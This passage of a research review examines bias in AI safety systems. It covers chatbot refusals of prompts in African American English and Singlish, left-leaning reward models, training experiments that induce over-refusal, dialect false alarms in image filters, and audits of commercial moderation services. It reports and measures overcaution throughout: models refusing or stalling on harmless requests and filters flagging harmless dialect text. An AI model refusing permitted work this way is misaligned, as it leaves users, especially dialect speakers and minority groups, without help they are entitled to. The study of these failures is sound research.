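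| Instruction in plain English, no biography | 5 | 95 | 4.5% |
| Instruction in Singlish, no biography | 2 | 16 | 0.8% |

Stated race had the clearest effect. Changing only the word "White" to "Black" in the biography raised the probability of a failure by 7.5 percentage points in a statistical model that accounted for each prompt's difficulty.

Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect sharply reduces refusals, but their figures don't support this for AAE. The fall in failures from 28.9% to 5.4% is between a prompt with a biography and one without, so both the biography and the dialect changed. Removing the "White" biography without changing the dialect cut failures from 20.7% to 4.5%. The fair comparison is between the two conditions without a biography, where AAE drew 116 soft failures and plain English drew 95. The difference in total failures, 119 against 100, is small enough to be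 chance if the two sets of prompts are treated as separate samples.

Singlish had 18 failures, far fewer than the 100 for plain English, and removing a biography can't account for that difference. But the Singlish and AAE instructions also contain a request for help that the plain one lacks, so even these conditions differ in more than dialect. A fuller design would have combined each biography with each dialect and kept the rest of the message the same.

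It is also unclear how many of these failures were refusals. Only 38 of the 1,743 were explicit statements that the model could not or would not answer. The other 98% included replies such as a request to "provide the full prompt". Haq and Saldías count these as soft refusals because the user didn't get the sentence they asked for. But the prompts were incomplete. One reads "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical", and a model that thinks this message was cut off by accident may sensibly ask for the rest.

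Haq and Saldías reply that confusion would affect every condition equally, because the fragments were the same. They found 706 fragments that Gemma completed in some conditions but not in others, and the gap between the "Black" and "White" biographies remained within that group. This argument works for the comparison between biographies, which differ by one word, but it doesn't show that the model was being cautious. A biography may make the message look more like the start of a conversation, and so make a fragment look more like an accident, though this doesn't explain why the word "Black" would add to the effect. Explicit refusals, the clearest sign of caution, were more common with the "White" biography (15 against 7), but there were too few to support a conclusion.

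The most defensible reading is that Gemma served people unequally when they stated their race, and that AAE made little difference to whether it completed the sentence. The earlier test of Llama 3.1 8B also found only slightly more refusals for AAE. Neither test shows that preference training was the cause, because neither compared a model before and after that training.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

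Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran a political version of a dialect test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on common human-preference datasets then scored every statement.

All three models gave left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was larger in the larger models, but these also had different training data, so size may not be the reason. The gap also varied widely by topic. According to the paper's regression coefficients, left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 reward points higher on climate change and 0.7 higher on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 higher on taxation.

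Fulay and colleagues tested how much reward models' left-leaning bias depends on human preferences, since left-leaning raters could explain it. They trained new reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, with no rater preferences. They removed the small amount of political content they could find and trained three sizes of a base model on each dataset. Eleven of the 12 resulting reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

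The researchers considered whether style could explain the lean, for example if words such as "not" appeared more often in both false and right-leaning statements. They trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words, and it reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets but not on the others. Pretraining remains a strong candidate, since a base model may already associate some political positions with factual writing. The lean could also come from the pairs themselves. If GPT-3.5 wrote more convincing left-leaning statements, any judge of quality would score them higher.

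Studies of what models write suggest that later training moves them to the left, though the studies disagree about where base models start. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used a language model to label the policy recommendations of other models. Chat models' recommendations mostly leaned left, and so did those of base models, but generally less strongly. Earlier work by Santurkar and others, cited by Fulay and colleagues, found that base models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning.

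A reward model that gives a higher score to a statement in favour of renewable energy doesn't necessarily give a higher score to refusing to help its opponents. To test that, a researcher would have to give the model a request from each side, with a refusal and a helpful answer to each, and compare the gap between the two answers' scores across sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to this test by giving chat models paired requests. An evaluator reads the responses to the same type of prompt about a left-coded and a right-coded topic, then scores unequal treatment from 0 to 2. The score covers framing, wording and the choice of information, so it could pick up an answer that is polite but evasive on one side only.

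All these statements are also calm. Matching style within each pair was right for measuring political lean, but it removes the anger that makes the city hall post a hard case. The missing test would keep the political position the same and change the tone, for example by pairing "The council sold us out again" with "The council has once more failed to represent residents."

### What rule-made dialect and single templates can show

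Rules are useful because they can convert thousands of prompts and responses into AAE in the format that reward models require, while keeping the content nearly constant. AAE speakers had checked the rules that Mire and colleagues used. For the grammar rules, three speakers judged sentence pairs and found each rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. For the spelling rules, linguistics students who speak AAE rated the converted social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

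The same students gave them only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Errors also accumulate in longer texts. If a response contained ten independent changes, each acceptable 91.4% of the time, all ten would be acceptable only about 41% of the time. Chatbot responses are often long enough for ten changes, and they use formal vocabulary that the spelling rules were not checked on. One converted answer advises the user to find "healthy wase to manned any negative feelings". An AAE speaker would probably mark that down too, so a low reward for it is not clear evidence of bias against AAE.

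Another reason for caution is that the converted responses evidently differ greatly from the way people write AAE online. Conversion raised the average African American share that the dialect classifier assigned to the responses only to 0.10, compared with 0.39 for real AAE texts and 0.19 for those texts' SAE translations. This comparison is rough because the responses are formal prose.

Texts by real speakers have the opposite weakness, because human translators change more than grammar. Elle used a separate model to score how similar in meaning the two halves of each pair were. Pairs made with grammar rules scored above 0.98 out of 1, and tweets with human translations scored 0.92. Some of the apparent dialect effect in the tweets could therefore come from a lost joke or a softened insult.

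Researchers can separate the effect of dialect from the effect of damaged text by adding a control. Hofmann and colleagues ran their test on text with random noise and on other dialects, including Appalachian English, and found that neither a general bias against errors nor a general bias against dialects could account for the stereotypes. Elle's comparison with typing errors served the same purpose: AAE lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems by about 3.1 points on average, while the errors and translations into other languages lowered it by no more than 1.2. A similar control for the reward models would be simple to run. Researchers could convert the benchmark with only the grammar rules, then with only the spelling rules, and then misspell the SAE text at the same rate. If the grammar rules alone still lowered accuracy, damaged spelling could not be the explanation.

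Using a single template is another problem, because the results may depend on its wording. Haq and Saldías used thousands of fragments but only one AAE instruction, and it contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", which looks like a mistake rather than a feature of the dialect. Adding more fragments would give a more precise estimate of how Gemma responds to that instruction, but the sample size for AAE would still be one. Hofmann and colleagues averaged their comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 over nine wordings of the question because small changes in wording could shift the results unpredictably.

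Mire and colleagues call for pairs written by people in the format of preference data. To test refusals, researchers would ask AAE speakers to write harmless requests in their own words, with many different phrasings, and to judge which response is better. Mire and colleagues had to assume that the original labels still held after conversion. New judgments from speakers would avoid that assumption, and a reward model that picked a refusal when speakers preferred the other response would be wrong by the standard of the people it was supposed to serve.

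## Experiments that change the training data

The earlier comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 can't isolate a cause. Researchers can come closer by training copies of one base model in the same way on different data. Any difference between the copies must then come from the data or from chance in the training runs.

The ideal experiment would train one copy of a model on the choices of African American English (AAE) speakers and another on outsiders' choices, then count how often each copy refuses harmless messages in AAE. The closest published experiments each cover only part of this. Some count refusals but vary the prompts instead of the raters, some vary the raters but measure toxicity instead of refusals, and some vary the dialect but train a filter.

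### What raters chose as "harmless"

Chehbouni and colleagues audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the source of the "Muslim" and "Jewish" word counts mentioned earlier. About 73% of the data concerns helpfulness. For the rest, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into giving harmful replies, then picked the more harmful of two. The other reply became the "harmless" one that models are trained to prefer.

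The workers had no definition of harm and interpreted it very differently. Some asked about bestiality or violent crime, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so these conversations count equally in training.

The auditors read a random tenth of the preferred "harmless" replies, about 4,200 in all, and sorted them by what the model had done.

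| Category | What the preferred reply did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful view of a minority | 43.7% |

The workers' choices may have been reasonable, since gibberish is less harmful than a toxic reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so training on such a choice gives the model no information that both replies were poor. The model learns to favor confused replies over toxic ones, and may start to produce confused replies itself.

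The categories are rough, and when the auditors labelled 400 conversations again, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately (kappa 0.50). One disputed reply to a question about Black Lives Matter wished the movement would think more carefully and be "less confrontational". One auditor called the reply harmful and another called it acceptable, and a crowdworker had preferred it to the alternative. A model trained on many such choices might respond to the city hall post with advice about tone, but one example can't show how common such choices are.

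### Training with and without identity terms

To see what a model learns from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose these older models, which lacked extensive safety training, so that they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness data, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset minus every example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms. They then generated 25 replies to each XSTest prompt and searched them for phrases typical of refusals.

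| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | Identity terms removed | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Identity terms removed | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
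| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Identity terms removed | 21.41% | 59.30% |

All three models almost never refused safe prompts when trained on the helpfulness data, but refused between 16% and 34% of them when trained on the full dataset. This is strong evidence that a preference dataset can cause over-refusal.

Some of these "refusals" probably reflect confusion rather than caution. The fully trained GPT-2 often produced replies such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking", which the phrase search counts as refusals. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on helpfulness data. The audit found that 44.5% of the preferred replies were failures of this kind. Users get no help either way, but fixing confusion requires a different remedy, since developers would need to give raters better replies to choose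 from.

The effect of removing identity terms is less clear. GPT-2's odds of refusing fell by about 40% for both safe and unsafe prompts, so it refused less overall without getting noticeably better at distinguishing the two. OPT improved slightly, because its odds of refusing fell more for safe prompts (22%) than for unsafe ones (13%). Pythia got worse, refusing slightly more safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones.

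Removing examples also shrinks the dataset and may change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness data. A fourth training set, with the same number of examples removed at random from each part, would have separated these effects from the effect of the identity terms.

The researchers also inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". These differences broadly matched the training data, where words such as "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness part.

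This large gap is what one would expect if the model had learned to associate some groups with harm. However, some of XSTest's discrimination prompts are safe only because the group is absurd, like the white grapes mentioned earlier. If the researchers replaced the grapes with real people, some of the new prompts may have been hostile, and more so for African Americans than for the young. The test also concerns group names, which a message in AAE may not contain.

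GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a more capable model might rely less on single words. But the experiment with cleaned-up harmful prompts, described earlier, found a similar overreaction to wording in Llama 3, a much newer model.

### Which stage of training creates a dialect gap

Chehbouni and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the preferred replies, then applied DPO, so their results show the effect of the dataset but not how much each step contributed. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared public models as base models, after instruction tuning, and after preference training.

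Their dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gave hints about a secret word without using forbidden words. The language model read the transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to guess the word.

The base models guessed correctly only about 5% of the time (Llama 2 7B) and 8% of the time (Mistral 7B), and accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between varieties. Instruction tuning improved accuracy on every variety, but more on some than on others.

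| Instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B | Gain, American English | Gain, Nigerian English | Gain, Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT, later trained into Zephyr | 29.3 points | 20.3 points | 15.2 points |
| OpenChat, later trained into Starling | 36.3 points | 27.9 points | 20.3 points |

After alignment, the gap between varieties of English was as large as 17.1 points, and most of it appeared during instruction tuning. Preference training changed much less than instruction tuning did. It significantly improved Zephyr's guesses for American English but made no significant difference to Starling's.

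This is evidence that preference training doesn't cause every dialect gap in a chat model, but it doesn't prove that instruction tuning created this one. A base model that can barely play the game would do poorly with both American and Indian players, which could hide any gap between them. Pretraining may have left a difference that appeared only after instruction tuning taught the model to play.

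The test is also only indirectly relevant to over-refusal, because the models guessed words rather than deciding whether to help, and none of the three varieties was AAE. The preference data for Zephyr and Starling came from GPT-4, so the experiment can't show what the models would have learned from human raters with a narrow background. Because different people played each game, some transcripts may have contained better hints.

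Ryan and colleagues also tested whether a bias in a reward model carries over to the chat model. They collected 554 opinionated questions about countries from Reddit. On average, Starling's reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the chat model trained with it did not seem to pick up the same bias. The dialect preferences of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested might likewise weaken or disappear before they reached users. Researchers can find out only by training a chat model with those reward models and testing it.

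### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues varied the raters. Each of their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the prompts were about gender. An "uncensored" model wrote the replies and was sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

Gender was the only trait that significantly predicted toxicity ratings. The paper says men rated replies "18% less toxic", but the underlying figure is an odds ratio of 0.82. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a reply a higher toxicity rating, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance. Black and White participants gave almost identical ratings, with an odds ratio of 1.02, and conservatives' ratings did not differ significantly from liberals'.

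The lack of an ethnic difference fits the earlier rating study in which African American and control raters found news comments toxic about equally often. But only 138 of the participants were Black, and prompts about gender are more likely to reveal disagreements between men and women than disagreements about race or dialect.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. For ethnicity and politics, the main comparison used ratings of emotional awareness, on which the groups had differed. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives'. These comparisons show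 that a model can learn a group's preferences, but not how training on Black participants' toxicity ratings would affect it.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. They also tried keeping only the first rating of each reply, which lowered toxicity by 0.15, about 0.08 less than averaging did. Both methods leave one rating per reply, so the amount of data can't explain the difference, but the average retains some information from the other raters.

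The poor result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret because participants disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so requiring unanimity must have discarded most of the training data. A five-point rating scale lowered toxicity more than a two-point scale did (0.24 versus 0.20).

Lower toxicity isn't necessarily an improvement for the users this report covers. Ali and colleagues gave their participants a definition of toxicity that included rudeness and disrespect, so a model could get a better score by removing the swearing from the city hall post or declining to edit it. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs, and the evaluation did not test dialect.

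### Image filters and five dialects

Developers of text-to-image programs often use a filter to block prompts for harmful pictures. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested how dialect affects these filters and then trained new ones on data containing different amounts of dialect. The new filters learn from texts labelled harmful or harmless, not from preferences.

For the first part, they had GPT-5.4 translate 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones into AAE and four other varieties. One harmless prompt describes a photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on it. NSFW-T, an open-source filter that blocks anything above 0.5, scored it 0.07 in Standard American English (SAE) and 0.69 in AAE.

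| Variety of English | Harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged | Harmless prompts LatentGuard flagged | Harmful prompts OpenAI's moderation tool caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

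NSFW-T wrongly flagged AAE prompts about twice as often as SAE prompts, and prompts in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans, almost three times as often. But it wrongly flagged Jamaican English prompts half as often as SAE prompts, so its error rate was not higher for every non-standard dialect.

OpenAI's moderation tool, by contrast, wrongly flagged no more than about 0.3% of harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in AAE and Jamaican English. The same happened in German, where it caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in the standard language and 24.1% in Bavarian. Speakers of these dialects are probably less protected rather than over-refused.

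LatentGuard caught 52% of harmful prompts in AAE and 37% in SAE. The paper calls this "over-flagging", but flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so this result alone means better detection in AAE. The evidence of over-flagging is that false alarms on harmless AAE prompts rose from 3.8% to 8.1%.

### Separating dialect from unusual text

A filter could react to dialect because it reacts to any unusual text. Kim and colleagues tested this with typing errors. They used CLIP, a model that represents text as a list of numbers, to measure how far each dialect version had moved from its SAE original. They then added random typos to the original until it had moved equally far, and calculated

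bias gap = change caused by dialect − change caused by typos

For harmless AAE prompts, dialect raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by 16.79 percentage points, while typos raised it by 0.03. The difference was 16.76 points for AAE and 28.29 for Chicano English, so general sensitivity to unusual spelling can't explain NSFW-T's errors. It might explain most of LatentGuard's, since AAE raised that filter's false positive rate by 4.29 points and typos alone raised it by 3.09.

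The typo test is less reliable for harmful prompts because a typo can hide the word that makes a prompt harmful, which explains part of the gap for these prompts. In one example, misspelling a description of a "fleshy monster" at a family dinner lowered its score from 0.77 to 0.13.

A larger concern is that the translations added new wording. One SAE prompt describes a boy in mid-air on a skateboard. In the AAE version he is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the NSFW-T score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. A filter that relies on alarming words might flag "sick" in any dialect.

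The Chicano English results need particular caution. Harmless prompts in that variety had an average CLIP similarity of 0.61 to their originals, only slightly more than the 0.56 between two different SAE prompts from the same category. Another model translated every dialect prompt back into SAE, and automated checks then found negligible differences in meaning and toxicity. But translating back could also remove slang that the first translation had added. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

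### How much dialect the training data needs

In the second part of the study, Kim and colleagues trained new filters from DistilBERT, the small language model behind NSFW-T. They kept the size of the training set constant and changed only the share of SAE. They also kept all versions of a prompt together when they divided the data, so that no filter's training data contained a translation of a prompt used to test it.

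| SAE share of training data | Average gap in false positive rate between a dialect and SAE | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| About 17% (equal shares of six varieties) | 0.0 points | 99.95% |

Each dialect prompt had the same label as its Standard American English original, so prejudice among raters can't have caused the gap. A lack of dialect examples in the training data was enough to cause it.

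The errors were almost entirely false alarms, and detection rates for harmful prompts in the dialects stayed within 0.1 points of the rate for SAE on average. This goes against the earlier expectation that scarce dialect data would make a model miss harm as well as flag harmless text. Scarce data is still a possible cause when a system makes only false alarms.

About 42 dialect prompts, or roughly eight per dialect, were enough to close the gap. They made up 1% of a training set of about 4,150 prompts. But the task was unusually easy, because the harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, and the same model translated both the training and the test prompts. Messages from real speakers vary far more, so a filter would probably need many more examples.

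It is also unclear whether the share or the number of AAE examples matters, because this experiment kept the total number of examples fixed. AAE makes up well under 1% of the pretraining collections that Deas and colleagues searched, but even a small share of a large dataset can be hundreds of examples.

At 99.5% SAE, the gap averaged 5.2 points but varied widely across the ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8. To compensate for the shortage of non-SAE examples, the researchers drew equally from every combination of dialect and label in each training step, which reduced the average gap to 3.0. A method that also focuses training on whichever group has the worst results reduced it to 2.9. Given the variation between runs, even the reduction to 3.0 is uncertain.

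Kim and colleagues call the gap a direct consequence of training on too little dialect text. Their experiment supports this for the filters they trained. It can't show why NSFW-T makes more errors in AAE and fewer in Jamaican English, because they did not vary its training data.

### Two remedies for over-refusal

Two recent studies changed how models learn to refuse rather than adding dialect examples. Both used instruction tuning on example refusals, not preference data.

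A typical refusal begins with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested which part makes models overcautious. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 responses to harmful requests, and changed only the form of those responses. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmful prompts from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

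| Form of the 256 safety responses | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% |
| Varied refusal phrases, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Removing the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of safe prompts the model answered, but made the model slightly less safe. The friendly opening did almost as badly as the refusal phrase, which suggests repetition matters more than wording. A model trained on hundreds of alarming prompts followed by the same opening can learn to produce that opening whenever an alarming word appears.

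Kim and Kim then created such an association deliberately by adding the stock phrase only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88% when no response had the phrase. It answered prompts containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" about as often as before. When one of those three was the chosen word, the pattern was similar but weaker. The pattern was less clear for "money", where the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the phrase was attached to a different word.

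This is direct evidence for one of the five routes described earlier, in which a word that appears mostly alongside refusals in the training data comes to trigger them. A reclaimed slur or a common AAE phrase could in principle become a trigger in the same way, but the experiment tested only ordinary English words, with 50 test prompts for each.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the same spillover mathematically. Suppose a model has just learned to refuse a harmful prompt A. To a first approximation, the effect on another prompt B is

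change in the probability of refusing B ∝ K(B, A)

K measures how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the model's output for another. The researchers found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that looked harmful, and that ordinary safety training left it high. As a result, teaching the model to refuse harmful prompts also taught it to refuse the harmless ones that resembled them.

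Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training. The model processes 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and training pushes its internal representations of the two sets apart. With this added stage, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. When the same 250 harmless prompts were instead added to ordinary safety training, the model answered 53% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

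The method made answers to general requests worse, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which preferred the refined model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 45.8% of the time. The XSTest results are inflated because the model had seen those prompts in training, so OR-Bench is the fairer test.

Neither study tested its remedy on dialect. Their over-refusal benchmarks use harmless prompts with alarming words or themes, which a model could learn to handle without getting better at understanding AAE.

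Giving reasons that name the requested act seems more likely to carry over to other dialects than contrastive refinement, because translating a sentence is the same act in any dialect. Contrastive refinement might not carry over if all its examples are in Standard American English. Researchers could add prompts in African American English, but they would need both harmless and harmful ones. If all of them were harmless, the model might learn to treat the dialect as a sign of safety and miss real threats written in it.

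## Audits of moderation systems on social media posts

Kim and colleagues could retrain their own image filters on different data. Outsiders can't retrain the moderation services that platforms use, but they can send a service thousands of posts and compare its classifications with human labels. This kind of black-box audit can measure how often a service makes mistakes and on what kinds of posts, but it can't show which part of the training caused them, because the auditor sees only the input text and the output score.

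### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). It is not known whether the first four services were developed with preference training. Google describes its service as a fine-tuned version of the language model PaLM 2, and the other three companies disclose even less. Perspective API is a smaller classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, and its documentation describes no use of preference data.

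The texts came from four English datasets with human or machine labels. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs or threats. In the table, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the share of hateful texts the service missed.

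| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

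OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a misprint. Half the ToxiGen texts are hateful, so the paper's 70.3% accuracy figure for OpenAI implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

The same service can flag too much on one dataset and too little on another. Perspective API flagged 42.3% of the harmless HateXplain posts but only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen texts, and it missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts. Its good results on Civil Comments may overstate how well it works, because Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, also published that dataset.

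Some of the errors depend on the cutoff score above which a service flags a text. To compare services without choosing a cutoff, Hartmann and colleagues calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so a platform could catch much more of the hate by lowering the cutoff, though it would also flag more harmless text. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52.2%, which is so close to guessing that no cutoff would make the scores useful.

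Hartmann and colleagues also used AUC to compare groups. The figures below are for Civil Comments. For each group, half of the test texts mentioned that group and half came from the whole dataset.

| Service | Women | Black people | Jewish people | Muslims | LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95% | 86% | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Google | 61% | 66% | 58% | 57% | 60% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 58% | 67% | 63% | 60% |
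| OpenAI | 79% | 73% | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| Perspective API | 94% | 87% | 93% | 89% | 86% |

Every service except Google's was clearly better at classifying comments about women than comments about Black or LGBTQIA+ people. A low AUC can come from false alarms, missed hate speech or both, so the table doesn't show which group's harmless posts a service would remove most often. The ranking of groups also varied by dataset. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service did slightly better on texts about Black people (87%) than on texts about women (82%).

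### Google's 99%

In the audit, Google's service had a false positive rate of up to 99% on ToxiGen texts about Jewish people and people with disabilities. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Since half of the 400 were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least 185. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen to err on the side of caution, and urge it to recalibrate the service.

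A simpler explanation may be that the tests counted some texts as hateful because of their topic. Google's service scores texts for topics such as "Religion & belief", "Health", "Politics" and "Finance" as well as for insults and threats. Hartmann and colleagues selected the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. Their appendix lists the topic categories in Google's configuration but doesn't specify which ones counted in which test. If the topics counted, a friendly sentence about a synagogue would register as hate because it was about religion.

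Several of the audit's other results fit this explanation. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "Mormon", "Hindu", "weapon" and "tax". On HateXplain, the AUC for texts about Jewish people was only 31%, so harmless texts usually scored higher than hateful ones. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" changed Google's scores less than Hartmann and colleagues expected. They found this hard to reconcile with the high false positive rates, but both words would raise a religion score, so swapping them would change little.

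If this is right, the 99% comes mostly from how the auditors combined the scores, rather than from what Google's service treats as hateful. A platform that combined the scores the same way would still remove the same posts, and might also remove the city hall post for being about politics.

### Measuring reliance on identity terms

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the services react to identity terms themselves by comparing the scores of sentences that differ only in the group named, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". They used 34 word pairs in about 25,700 pairs of short template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

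Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of all five services. The effect was strongest for "gay", which scored on average 0.24 higher than its counterpart on a scale from 0 to 1. "LGBTQ+" scored 0.05 higher. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jewish people, but only in harmless sentences. Terms for Black people and women had small effects, and terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

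These differences depend partly on the comparison word. Averaged across the services, "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, "Being Black is fun" 0.31 and "Being White is fun" 0.33. All three words name a race, and "white" may have become associated with hate in the training data. A small gap between "black" and "white" could therefore mean that a service reacts to both. "Straight" has many meanings unrelated to identity, which could make the score for "gay" look high by comparison.

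In a second test, the researchers hid different combinations of words in texts that a service had misclassified, to measure how much each word contributed to the score (its Shapley value). For OpenAI's service, the words that contributed most to false alarms on ToxiGen were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. Cheerful words had the opposite effect, and "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts get past OpenAI's service. Since the researchers analysed only errors, the test doesn't show how often the same words appeared in texts that the services judged correctly.

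The audit also illustrates how a filter could learn this behavior. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral identity terms had a "hateful" label, as did 97% of those with a term for Muslims. A filter trained on such data could learn to respond to the word itself, as Kim and Kim's model did with "shoot". The companies haven't disclosed whether they trained on similar data.

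### What kinds of harmless text the services flagged

Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms from ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by type. The table leaves out the texts they were unsure about.

| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
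| Slur used without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Abuse of a target that is not a protected group | 4% | 2% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Profanity | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Hateful, in the researchers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

Counter-speech means replies that challenge hate, often by quoting it. The last row contains texts that the dataset labelled harmless but the researchers considered hateful, so about one in eight of Perspective's supposed false alarms may have been correct.

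These are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. The false positive rate for dialect would be

overall false positive rate × (dialect's share of false alarms ÷ dialect's share of harmless texts)

Hartmann and colleagues did not count the dialect texts that the services passed, so their audit shows that such errors happen but not that dialect makes them more likely. Dialect texts made up 7% of the harmless texts that OpenAI's service flagged. If 2% of all the harmless texts were in dialect, the service flagged those 3.5 times as often as harmless texts in general, but if 14% were, it flagged them half as often. The same limitation applies to counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

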